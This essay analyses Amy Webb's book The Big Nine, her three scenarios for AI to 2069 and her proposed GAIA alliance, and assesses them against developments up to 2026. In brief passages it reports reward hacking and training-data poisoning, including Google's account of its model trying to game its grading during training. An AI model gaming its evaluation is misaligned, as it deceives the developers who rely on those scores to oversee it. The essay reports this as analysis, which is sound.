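# Amy Webb's three AI scenarios in The Big Nine and her proposed global alliance, GAIA

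## The book, the nine companies and the use of scenarios

*The Big Nine* (2019) is a book by the American futurist Amy Webb about the companies that build artificial intelligence and the futures their choices could lead to. Webb reported on technology from Japan and Hong Kong early in her career. In 2006 she founded the Future Today Institute, a consulting firm, and she teaches strategic foresight at New York University's Stern School of Business. On her website, Webb describes the book as having three parts. Part I explains what AI is and how nine large companies came to lead its development. Part II tells three stories about the next fifty years, one optimistic, one pragmatic and one catastrophic. Part III proposes remedies for the problems in the stories, including an international body called GAIA. Each part depends on the one before it, so a mistake about the nine companies in Part I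 would affect the remedies in Part III.

### The nine, and whom they answer to

The six American companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Apple, which Webb calls the "G-MAFIA" after their initials. The three Chinese companies, or "BAT", are Baidu, which runs a search engine; Alibaba, an online retailer; and Tencent, whose business spans social networking and payments. In Rotman Insights Hub's *The future of AI*, an interview from spring 2019, Webb explained that the American firms had for years worked independently of the government and of one another.

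Her starting argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few firms hold what AI development needs: data, patents, cloud computing and the most sought-after researchers.
2. The six American firms answer to shareholders, who want products and returns soon.
3. The three Chinese firms answer to the state, which has its own plans for AI.
4. So the public's long-term interest steers neither group.

The claim about resources was easy to defend in 2019. Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* (2019) put the combined value of the nine at about $4.9 trillion and reported that they employed most of the world's top AI talent, a group numbering only in the thousands. According to VentureBeat's *Amy Webb's The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI* (2019), Webb's annual trends report had already credited them with the most control over cloud computing, research, data and the popular frameworks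 (the software toolkits other developers use to build AI). Webb also told Rotman that although the American firms market many of their systems as open source, a business that starts using them can't untether itself afterwards.

Webb illustrated shareholder pressure with a Google earnings call from early 2019. In PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book, "The Big Nine"* (2019), she said that Google disclosed heavy spending on research and development, and investors "freaked out" about the margins. She argued that the US government no longer had a large pool of money for basic research, so six companies were building the country's AI without the freedom to work on something that might not end in a product.

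Webb was more certain about China than her evidence allowed. She told Rotman that Beijing had assigned autonomous driving to Baidu and health to Tencent, which is a concrete claim about state direction. But when the PBS interviewer asked whether the Chinese companies were part of a larger geopolitical strategy, she answered that "nothing on paper would affirm that" and that from her vantage point it was happening anyway. She may well be right, but her claim is still an inference, whereas anyone can look up an American company's duty to its shareholders.

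Webb treats the lack of long-term planning in the United States as a more basic problem than monopoly. The host of CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019* asked her whether the core issue was the consolidation of brains and capital combined with a lack of transparency. She said no, the core issue was that nobody in Washington, New York or Silicon Valley did any long-term planning, and she credited China with a long tradition of it. On her account, the American firms fail the public by not looking far ahead, while the Chinese firms fail it because the state's long-term planning serves the Communist Party's purposes.

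ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis that read the book together in 2022, criticised this asymmetry, finding Webb extremely forgiving of the G-MAFIA's profit motive and overly critical of the BAT. But Webb gives all nine companies the benefit of the doubt. She said in Marketplace's *An artificial intelligence battle is coming between the U.S. and China* that they "are our best hope for the future", and her hostility is mostly towards the Chinese government. VentureBeat's reviewer noted that the scenarios make little attempt to imagine what becomes of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and focus on the Chinese government instead.

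### Three stages of AI and one data record

Webb sorts AI into three stages, and her scenarios move through them over the decades. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) performs a single task as well as a person or better. Her everyday examples are anti-lock brakes, fraud checks on bank cards and the beeping of a car in reverse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle broader cognitive tasks because its builders design it to think "like we do", and Webb asks who that "we" is. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be entirely beyond human ability. According to Principus' *The Big Nine*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter notes, Webb expects such a system to make decisions using a logic alien to humans, and she describes an "intelligence explosion" in which machines keep improving themselves.

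Webb's distinction between ANI and AGI is dated because it has no obvious place for current models. A single commercial model in 2026 can write software, prove theorems and draft letters, which is more than one task, without matching people across the full range of tasks.

The other recurring element of the scenarios is the personal data record, or PDR. Goodreads' *The Big Nine Quotes*, a collection of passages copied out by readers, includes Webb's definition of it as "a single unifying ledger" of everything a person generates through internet and phone use, along with school and work histories, legal and financial records, travel, dating, health and shopping. She thought the email address people use to log in to everything else was already a primitive version. She argued that the nine companies would push people to accept the full version because a richer record makes their services more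 efficient.

Webb called the PDR a probable near-term outcome and put it in all three scenarios. Ownership of the records separates the good future from the bad ones. Individuals own their records in the optimistic scenario, while the G-MAFIA own them outright in the catastrophic one.

### Why scenarios and not a forecast

A forecaster estimates what will happen and how likely it is, while a scenario writer works out a detailed, consistent account of what would follow from certain choices or conditions. Scenario writers usually produce several accounts so that readers can prepare for more than one outcome. The management magazine strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He relied on stories because there were almost no past cases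 from which to calculate the odds.

The oil company Shell later took up scenarios for business planning. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives the reasoning of Pierre Wack, one of the founders of that work. He argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will look much like today. Their forecasts are therefore reasonably good until a major shift, when companies most need them to be right.

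Webb's own method had six steps at the time of the book. She explained it in FUTURES Podcast's *Think Like a Futurist w/ Amy Webb*:

1. Collect weak signals of change from the fringes of technology and society, and map how they connect. A carmaker that does this stops asking about the future of cars and asks about the future of moving people, pets and objects.
2. Look for patterns in the map that might be trends.
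3. Try to knock those candidates down. Around 2013 many companies invested in check-in badges on the app Foursquare, when the trend that lasted was location-based services in general.
4. Work out the trend's timing and trajectory.
5. Write scenarios and draw up a strategy from them.
6. Test the strategy.

The podcast combines the last two steps into "developing a strategy"; the fuller version comes from O'Reilly's summary of Webb's 2017 article. Her firm has since expanded the method to ten steps, according to Business Data Solutions' *Webb — Bringing True Strategic Foresight Back to Business* (2026).

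Science News reported in *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* that Webb drew on patent filings, policy briefings and interviews, among other sources, for *The Big Nine*. Such evidence can be very useful in the early steps, for judging whether a trend is real, but much less so for a story set in 2069. Webb seems to accept this. "I have absolutely no idea what the future is," she said on the podcast, describing her job as finding likely paths from what is true today. She still attached percentages to the three scenarios in 2019, which makes them somewhat closer to forecasts.

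According to Principus, Webb offers the public scenarios as a tool for coping with probability neglect, an idea she takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) described how people feeling strong emotion focus on a bad outcome and disregard how unlikely it is. He was writing a year after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans had given up flying. Webb presumably thinks that people who have worked through several futures in detail will be less swayed by the most frightening one.

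It isn't clear that scenarios have this effect, and they may have the opposite one. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on AI scenarios in security policy, list probability neglect among the harms that frightening scenarios can cause. They also list the conjunction fallacy, in which people tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added event can only make the whole less likely. If a scenario combines ten independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

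Montgomery and Nelson still see a use for scenarios. When nobody can estimate the odds, they think a good scenario can expose weaknesses that a calculation would miss. They cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack that revealed a lack of surge capacity in American hospitals. They advise writing several scenarios, avoiding emotionally fraught ones and watching for unstated assumptions. Webb did write several, but her catastrophic scenario is highly fraught. She told PBS that it had scared a lot of early readers, which she intended because she wanted people to change course.

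Webb assumes, without saying so, that no new actors will become dominant. Over the fifty years her scenarios cover, American companies merge or fade, but power stays with the survivors of the nine companies she listed in 2019 and with the Chinese government.

### Did these nine decide?

In December 2026, seven years after the book came out, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google was among Webb's nine. OpenAI already existed when she wrote, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In China, too, a company outside the BAT became famous when DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that anyone could download.

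The US government's view of which AI companies matter has also changed. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (December 2026) named the six companies behind safety commitments to the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google and Meta were on Webb's list, but so were Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM, which were not among the six.

The newcomers are also large. Nvidia designs the chips on which most developers train their models. It took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Anthropic finished its first day on the stock market worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026), which is more than a third of the combined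 value of all nine companies when the book came out.

Some of the resources Webb counted were poor barriers to new competitors. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Researchers also changed employers or started companies. Computing power was a stronger barrier because newcomers could not get it from published research or by hiring, so they had to go to the firms that owned data centres.

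The best reply for Webb's defenders is that several of her nine companies invest in or supply the companies that displaced them. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at around $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which announced the same month that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips. Building has continued since then, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

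The strength of this reply depends on whether funding a company means controlling what it does, and the evidence is mixed. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but had almost no warning when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Within days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and the rest of the staff, and Altman was back in charge. An investor with that much leverage can shape the outcome of a crisis, but this is much weaker than Webb's claim to Marketplace that nine companies "control the future of artificial intelligence". The reply also doesn't account for Nvidia, which sells to nearly everyone, or DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund.

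Webb's more general claim still holds. A handful of companies in two countries build the most capable AI, and three of her nine (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) still own much of the computing on which the others depend. Different companies now largely control the chips, data centres and models, whereas she expected the same few firms to control all three. Her point about shareholders is, if anything, stronger now. In 2019 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic, which now has a share price, did not exist.

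## The three scenarios and why they diverge

Webb tells the three stories in stages, under headings dated 2029, 2049 and 2069. She sorts them by the quality of the decisions behind them, and a scenario is optimistic if people made the best decisions they could. Their lives may still be hard, as she explained in a 2019 HuffPost interview, *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*

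### Optimistic: the companies cooperate

In this scenario, Google, Microsoft and other AI companies join democratic governments in the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation (GAIA) in 2023 and declare AI a public good. According to VentureBeat, China's AI strategy motivates Washington to spend so much on research that the companies no longer depend on each new advance to satisfy shareholders. The six American companies agree on one standard for personal data records, and they act as custodians of the data and of AI without owning either.

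Life in 2029 is "comfortably nudged". Devices from different companies work together, even across borders, and a common format for medical records lets people get care outside hospitals. In later decades, doctors sequence genomes at birth, and people choose whether to share theirs for treatment or matchmaking. IBM builds a Socratic AI that helps journalists find new angles on a story, and governments use AI to resettle people displaced by climate change.

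Researchers also now test general AI by whether it contributes something people could not achieve alone, rather than whether it thinks exactly as people do. As AI approaches superhuman ability, GAIA and the nine companies limit how fast it can improve itself and add constraints that keep humans in the loop.

Readers of the book give different accounts of China's part in this. According to Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, China chooses to stay out of GAIA and loses influence around the world. According to ProSPER, a destabilised Chinese economy forces the government to give up its authoritarian agenda so that it can join. The two accounts probably describe different stages of the same plot, in which China stays out at first and joins later under economic pressure.

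### Pragmatic: small fixes and two closed systems

In this scenario, everyone admits that AI has problems, but nobody will give up short-term profit to solve them. Webb calls the results "paper cuts", some of which are technical. AI systems learn to win by exploiting their scoring rules (reward hacking), and attackers slip poisoned data into training sets.

The market then narrows to two incompatible systems, Google's operating system for everything and "Applezon", a joint rival built by Apple and Amazon. People lease wearable devices that replace smartphones, and the lease includes access to their own data record. Someone whose record is in one system may struggle to get health care, banking or travel through the other. The devices annoy people with repeated health reminders. AI replaces waves of middle managers, leaving most large companies with only skilled workers and senior management.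 By 2049, Facebook is gone and Microsoft maintains old systems.

China meanwhile extends its control over southern Africa and Asia, ends its economic dependence on the West and equips its military with brain-machine interfaces. The American companies put speed ahead of safety and left their AI open to attack, so China can hack the devices Americans rely on. By 2069 the United States has become the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where China can control the banks, hospitals, light switches and refrigerators.

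### Catastrophic: three castes and an extermination

In the third story, the American companies own the data records outright and build their own version of China's social credit system, which scores citizens' behaviour and rations services by score. Households become Google, Apple or Amazon families, and people marry within their own system. Apple families are rich, while Amazon families are poor but have free gadgets. The companies enforce their idea of a good life and record "noncompliance" when someone skips the weekly infrared sauna. The US government treats the companies as suppliers rather than long-term partners. China colonises Latin America and shuts the West out of its AI systems.

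The ending then takes four steps:

1. Google, Apple and Amazon use their concentrated wealth to develop medical nanorobots, which people receive by injection.
2. The nanorobots lengthen lives. The world's population passes ten billion while climate change reduces the land and resources available.
3. Lights fail, smart glasses cut out and satellites drift off course. Customers blame the manufacturers until security experts link the faults and trace them to China.
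4. China decides that its survival depends on the remaining resources. It builds a superintelligence, in Webb's words, "to exterminate the populations of America and our allies", and the system turns the nanorobots against the people carrying them.

Reviewers have mixed up some details of the scenarios. Business Post's *A tech expert's dire warnings of a bleak dystopian future* describes China releasing a virus, whereas both ProSPER and Life Club's *The Big Nine Summary and Review* describe an attack through the nanorobots. VentureBeat merges the pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios, so the digital occupation seems to lead to the extermination. But Applezon and the occupation belong to the pragmatic scenario, and Apple and Amazon are rivals in the catastrophic one. VentureBeat also attributes the occupation to a Chinese AGI, while Principus' more detailed notes attribute it to an ASI.

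| | Optimistic | Pragmatic | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data record | Individuals | Google and Applezon control access through leases | The American companies |
| Do the American firms cooperate? | Yes, on common standards | Only within two rival blocs | No, they run three closed systems |
| What Washington does | Adopts a national strategy and funds research | Has no coherent strategy and lets firms compete for its money | Buys from the firms without planning with them |
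| What China does | Loses influence, then joins GAIA | Expands in Africa and Asia and hacks American devices | Expands in Latin America and locks the West out |
| How AGI and ASI arrive | GAIA oversees AGI and slows self-improvement before ASI | Firms rush AI to market, and China builds ASI | Firms race each other, and China builds ASI as a weapon |
| How it ends, in 2069 | Humans remain in the loop | China controls American systems | China kills the populations of the US and its allies |

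### Which choices matter

Two early choices separate the optimistic scenario from the others. If the US government pays for basic research, the companies can afford to test their systems before selling them, which leaves China fewer flaws to exploit. If the companies adopt a common format for data records, people can change providers without being locked in by the company that holds their data. Life Club's summary adds that an attacker could take the whole country hostage more easily if only a couple of operating systems linked all its devices. Webb doesn't seem to worry that a common data format could also give attackers a shared target.

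A choice that separates the pragmatic story from the catastrophic one is much harder to find. Webb told Rotman Insights Hub that people make "minor tweaks" in the pragmatic story and miss all the signals in the catastrophic one. She told HuffPost that they preserve the status quo in the pragmatic story, but see all the evidence and still make the worst decisions in the catastrophic one. Science News described the worst case as the nine companies continuing business as usual, which sounds a lot like preserving the status quo. In both stories, the companies compete, Washington has no plan and China builds the superintelligence.

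The extermination depends on nanorobots, a shortage of resources and a decision in Beijing to commit mass murder. American neglect might explain why the country is defenceless, but it doesn't explain that decision. Webb has really described a single point of divergence, with two possible outcomes if things go badly.

### What 10, 50 and 40 percent can mean

In spring 2019 Webb gave the optimistic scenario a 10 percent chance, the pragmatic one 50 percent and the catastrophic one 40 percent. She told Rotman that the answer changed with "the whims of the president". She told PBS that the most likely future lay between the two bad scenarios, and told CXOTalk that she was struggling to build a model that ended any other way.

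Taken literally, her figures put a 90 percent chance on China occupying or destroying the United States. She can hardly have meant that, since she told HuffPost that it is "mathematically impossible" to work out how the future will turn out. The figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for any other outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from 2025, includes one that Webb leaves out, "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses, American investment stalls, and Europe builds small, cheap models suited to its own languages. That scenario also looks wrong now, because it had models still struggling with basic reasoning in 2026, but in 2019 a stall was a serious possibility.

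Webb's figures make more sense if each stands for a way of making decisions. The 10 percent is then roughly her confidence that governments and companies would accept short-term losses to cooperate. An adviser can reasonably offer a judgement like that, but nobody could check it later without first agreeing on what counts as a minor fix.

Webb gave new odds at SXSW, the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. Dealerscope (2022) reported that she gave a catastrophic scenario for AI in 2027 an 80 percent chance and an optimistic one 20 percent. A year later she gave the same odds for 2033, according to the BBC's festival report, *AI*, and to Serviceplan (2023), an advertising agency whose staff attended. Serviceplan also reported that she gave even odds to a separate pair of scenarios, set in 2038, about AI tools in medicine and other work.

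The move from 10 to 20 percent doesn't mean that Webb had become more hopeful, because she had also dropped the middle scenario, shortened the horizon and made the catastrophe far milder. In the 2033 version, companies scrape people's data, a handful of firms hold more power, and AI systems wrongly predict what people want. Marketing Mag reported that Webb finds two outcomes easier to talk about and accepts that there are countless others.

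Webb's odds of 80 and 20 percent are hard to score because neither covers a mixture of her scenarios. For 2027, her optimistic scenario included conversational search, labels on AI content and bans on some biometric surveillance in public places. Her catastrophic one included fake images and videos that nobody could tell from real ones. By December 2026, people had both conversational search and very convincing fake video, and the European Union had banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

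### Objections to the stories

ProSPER's members felt that all three scenarios amounted to a cold war between the United States and China. HuffPost's interviewer objected that readers from anywhere else could only pick a side, and that the sides were less distinct than Webb portrayed them, since Apple had agreed in 2018 to store its Chinese customers' iCloud data with a state-owned company. Even in the optimistic scenario, the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan lead GAIA. In it, Webb also suggests that American universities could pressure Beijing by banning Chinese students.

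Webb's best reply is that China was already building a system that other countries would find hard to leave. In *Episode 94* of Voices in AI, she pointed to 58 pilot countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, where China was building telecommunications networks as well as roads. She argued that with enough customers inside that system, China could shut everyone else out.

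Webb was right that the United States and China would lead, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, credits her with foreseeing a technological cold war. But China's influence has not spread through a lockout. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1084 Transcript* (2026), the technologist Harper Reed said many entrepreneurs outside the United States rely on Chinese models because they can download and run them freely, and Webb agreed. None of her three scenarios has China gaining ground by giving its AI away, or other countries taking what they want from both sides.

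ProSPER also objects that in the optimistic scenario almost everyone hands all their information to the same companies. People can withdraw a company's access to their record, but Webb expects few to do so because they will have learned to trust the firms. The group thought the result resembled the Chinese system she condemns. In her defence, a record that people own and can move does prevent the lock-in of the pragmatic scenario. It does much less to limit surveillance, since a company learns just as much from a record it borrows as from one it owns. Webb told HuffPost that the people running these companies have motives beyond profit and blamed pressure from shareholders. Even if she is right about their motives, a company will still have access to the data after a trustworthy manager leaves.

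VentureBeat's reviewer found that parts of the book, especially the worst case, began to sound like science fiction, but added that any honest look several decades ahead will seem strange. That is a fair defence of the nanorobots, but the catastrophic scenario also conflicts with Webb's own view of the danger. Warwick quotes her as writing that "we're not heading toward a single catastrophe" but towards a steady erosion of humanity, and she told PBS that generations of slowly lost freedom would be almost worse than one bomb. The pragmatic scenario fits that view well, but the catastrophic one replaces slow erosion with a massacre, which draws attention away from the danger she considers more likely.

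### The milestones so far

Few of the scenarios' dates have passed, and the early events did not happen as described. No coalition of companies and democracies declared AI a public good in 2023. Apple and Amazon have not merged their systems. Instead, Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini, a partnership between companies in Webb's two separate blocs. Facebook fades away in both bad scenarios, but its parent company, Meta, was among the six firms that made safety commitments to the White House in 2026.

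Webb's prediction of "paper cuts" has held up better. Reward hacking is now a routine problem for developers. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

Her timetable for AI itself looks much too slow. According to Life Club, she expected AGI in the 2040s and ASI in 2070. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 that length was about an hour on METR's largely software tasks. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and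 harder set, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

This matters most for the optimistic scenario, in which GAIA has decades to mature before anyone has to slow AI's self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work that August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. If AI is already doing this much of the work of improving AI, the limits Webb puts at the end of the scenario should come much earlier.

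### How Webb describes AI's course now

Webb still expects a long process. In November 2026, she told a Deutsche Bank webinar that AI is a general-purpose technology still near its beginning and that its effects could play out over decades, MacroBusiness reported. She recalled that earlier bursts of enthusiasm, including the one in the 1980s, were followed by disappointment, while the underlying technology kept developing.

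Her evidence comes largely from companies trying to use AI. She told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that executives were stuck in "pilot purgatory", and that one client had run 14 or 15 trials since the start of the year without expanding any of them. She expects something like a bust in corporate AI spending. Lichtenberg also cites a Bain & Company survey of 951 companies, in which nearly 40 percent of those that measured their savings from AI had saved less than 10 percent, though nine in ten of all those surveyed were still raising their AI budgets.

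This is compatible with METR's figures, because models can improve every few months while most businesses fail to make use of them. But slow adoption by ordinary businesses is weak evidence about AI developers, who are quick to use their own tools and whose work determines how soon AGI arrives.

Webb's view of China has shifted in tone more than in substance. In *Trends are not enough*, a March 2026 Masters of Scale interview, she predicted that within ten years "China's going to leapfrog us". She said China was building the infrastructure for its whole population to use AI, while American companies competed over the "shiniest stuff" and the United States had no plan. The White House had published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, but she evidently didn't count it. Two months after the interview, on TWiT, she said Chinese models were only a couple of months behind American ones. She also said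 the United States could learn from the practical way people in China talk about AI and jobs.

Webb is more critical of American companies than she was in 2019. She told Masters of Scale that Americans live in a "corporate panopticon", where millions of separate organisations watch them all the time, and compared it with state surveillance in China. ProSPER had made much the same comparison in 2022 to criticise her optimistic scenario.

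## GAIA, the proposed international body

Webb uses the name GAIA for two somewhat different things. In the optimistic story, it is an institution that already works. *The future of AI depends on 9 companies* (TechTalks, 2020) quotes a passage in which its members gain "enough influence and control" over time to prevent an apocalypse. In the last chapter, Webb proposes GAIA to real governments. She thinks China is unlikely to join, but she wants the members to invite the Communist Party's leaders and the three Chinese companies anyway.

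Webb decides how Beijing reacts in the story, so the story can't count as evidence for her recommendation, which needs separate support.

### Members, staff and powers

The United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan would lead GAIA. Webb told CXOTalk that it would have member states, like the United Nations or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear programmes. Unlike those bodies, it would also include the big technology companies, so the firms whose systems GAIA tested would have a say in running it. Its staff would come from all member countries. According to TechTalks, they would include AI researchers, sociologists, economists, game theorists, futurists and political scientists, and would be diverse in class, gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality.

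In Silicon Republic's *Futurist Amy Webb envisions how AI technology could go off the rails* (2019), Webb said GAIA would set and enforce standards, test advanced systems before their commercial release, and monitor AI as it moves from narrow to general to superintelligent.

GAIA's standards might, for example, help measure bias. Webb told Rotman Insights Hub that the field had no common baseline for measuring bias and no goals for reducing it. With a shared test, hospitals in Osaka and Toronto could compare how often two diagnostic systems fail for the same groups of patients. Webb also wanted GAIA to repair biased datasets and to model the possible effects of a sudden advance in one part of AI.

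Webb favours testing AI systems in contained environments, where a faulty system can't affect the outside world. The timing is a weakness, because developers now use powerful models internally before selling them, partly to build the next ones. A test just before commercial release could miss the period in which a self-improving system is most dangerous.

Webb was less clear about enforcement. In March 2019 Axios reported that she wanted an oversight body "with enforcement power", similar to the IAEA. About a month later she told CXOTalk that GAIA would not function as a regulator and would attract members mainly through economic incentives. On a charitable reading, the two accounts are compatible because GAIA could punish members by withdrawing benefits, such as shared research or access to one another's markets, but Webb named no penalty in either interview.

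Monitoring is GAIA's most ambitious power, since in Webb's story it lets the alliance slow AI's self-improvement in time. Inspectors would need to see training runs inside the companies and have an agreed sign that a system had passed from one stage to the next. Webb's stages don't supply that sign, because today's models fall somewhere between narrow and general AI, and inspectors could argue for years about how to classify them.

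### The social contract and the Human Values Atlas

Webb wants GAIA to write a new social contract between citizens and the nine companies, balancing individual liberties against the wider good. Webb starts from the principle that humanity should be at the centre of AI's development. Her more specific principles include these:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and explainable, and a system that causes harm should be able to report what went wrong.
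- The nine companies must put safety above speed.
- Everyone who designs, builds or deploys AI should work under a published code of conduct.
- People should have the right to interrogate AI systems, and terms of service should be plain enough for a third grader, a child of eight or nine.
- Personal data records should be opt-in and share a standard format. No single party should have complete control of them, and they should, as far as possible, have protection against use by authoritarian regimes.

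GAIA could enforce some of these far more easily than others. An inspector can check whether a company has published a code of conduct, but any company can claim to put humanity at the centre. The demand for explainability is fairly clear, but developers still can't fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so a strict reading would rule out most current AI.

If China stayed out, the contract would cover only six of the nine companies. It also doesn't mention OpenAI or Anthropic. A rule that applied to any developer above a certain size would have stayed relevant longer than one that applied to a list of firms.

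Webb also proposes a Human Values Atlas, which every AI project would have to follow. She means it to be an evolving record of how values differ between cultures. This is more honest than claiming a timeless consensus, but a developer can't simply follow a record of disagreement. Suppose the Atlas shows that families in one country expect to hear a grave diagnosis before the patient does, while patients in another expect to hear it first. A company selling a medical assistant in both countries would still need a rule for a patient who moves between them, or whose family disagrees with the custom. Someone at GAIA would have to write that rule, and could use the Atlas only to predict who was likely to object.

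### The argument and two test cases

Webb's case for GAIA rests on four premises:

1. National governments can't manage AI on their own.
2. A group of democracies can agree on common rules.
3. If the group shuts China out, China will eventually want to join.
4. The group can detect and punish breaches of its rules.

Two hypothetical cases help to assess the GAIA proposal. In one, an American company that belongs to GAIA releases a powerful system without submitting it for testing. In the other, a laboratory in a country outside GAIA comes close to AGI before any member does.

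Webb told CXOTalk that country-level regulation is "a terrible idea". She argued that a rule must be specific to be enforceable, and that specific rules about AI soon go out of date because the field moves so fast. But an international rule would go out of date just as quickly, and a large group of governments usually takes longer than a single legislature to revise one. ProSPER also notes that Webb compares AI to roads and clean air, which governments commonly regulate.

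National action could be enough for the American company, which has staff and bank accounts in the United States. Congress could require the test and fine the company for skipping it. Webb's premise is much stronger for the foreign laboratory, which no American law can reach directly.

Governments have tried several times since the book came out to reach agreement among democracies on AI, without much success. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers dropped panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute, according to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025). They also moved a discussion of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety report to a side event. Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future "by handwringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's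 closing statement, which China signed.

The G7 meeting in June 2026 was friendlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition, and Canada supported the idea. But The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported no binding commitments, and said the G7's efforts since 2023 had produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation.

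Some people in allied countries want a different alliance. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", capable countries behind the United States and China, build frontier models together, partly to protect their sovereignty. Webb assumed that America's allies would gather around American companies, but they may prefer to depend less on those companies.

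Democracies can probably agree on principles, but both test cases require more than that. America's partners would have to persuade Washington to let them punish an American company. If a foreign laboratory were close to AGI, the members would surely agree they had a problem, but many would want to suspend the testing rules to catch up.

**Pressure on China.** According to Life Club, GAIA's members would prosper by sharing knowledge and building on one another's advances, and China would ask to join so as not to fall behind. It would then have to accept GAIA's values. Webb was more guarded with CXOTalk, saying China would cooperate in a meaningful way only if its economy "still wins". Her fallback was to gather enough other countries to have leverage and to plan for cyber conflict with China.

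Historical precedent partly supports her proposal. Axios reported that she took inspiration from the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Soviet Union sent a delegation but never joined either institution, and Russia became a member of both in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. China, by contrast, entered the world trade system in 2001 after about 15 years of negotiations. It accepted many economic rules to gain access to markets, but it kept its political system. GAIA would ask more of China, because its principles include protecting people's data from governments like China's.

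American chip policy is a closer parallel. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China has responded by putting more effort into making its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Webb, because export controls exclude a country without offering it a way in, whereas GAIA would offer membership. Still, it suggests that a large country can respond to exclusion by building a substitute.

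Webb worried that China would use the Belt and Road Initiative to exclude American firms, telling PBS that countries in it might one day give companies a version of the social credit score and that American firms without a score might be unable to do business there. Stanford HAI's *A new economic world order may be based on sovereign AI* describes the initiative as a possible trade area for AI agents, alongside another that India hopes to build with its Citizen Stack software. A country outside GAIA would lose less if it could choose among several such areas.

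The pressure on China to join also depends on GAIA's members being ahead in AI development. If a Chinese laboratory neared AGI first, the members would be most eager for China to join, but it would have the least reason to do so.

GAIA would easily catch the American firm, because product releases are public, but punishing it would be harder. Even the IAEA can't impose sanctions. Its board refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. A body built on that model could not punish an American or Chinese company if that company's government objected.

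The foreign laboratory is also much harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Analysts might infer a large training run from chip purchases or electricity use, but a non-member would have no duty to let anyone check. GAIA would therefore have the most control over the American company, which national law could already handle, and the least over the foreign laboratory, even though the laboratory is the better reason for having an international body.

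### Who is missing from the leadership

ProSPER's members objected that none of the countries leading GAIA is in the Global South, although Webb spends much of the book arguing that AI's builders are too alike. They also said that all the leaders were Western, which overlooks Japan, but their main objection is sound. The UN's advisory body on AI examined several prominent governance efforts and found that the G7 countries took part in all of them, while more than a hundred other countries took part in none.

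A defender of GAIA could reply that somebody has to start and a small group can start sooner. TechTalks reports that GAIA would invite every state and draw experts from every member. It would also give poorer countries an alternative to accepting Chinese infrastructure on Beijing's terms. This answers the charge that Webb wants to keep them out, but countries that join later would have little influence because the data formats, tests and principles would already be in place.

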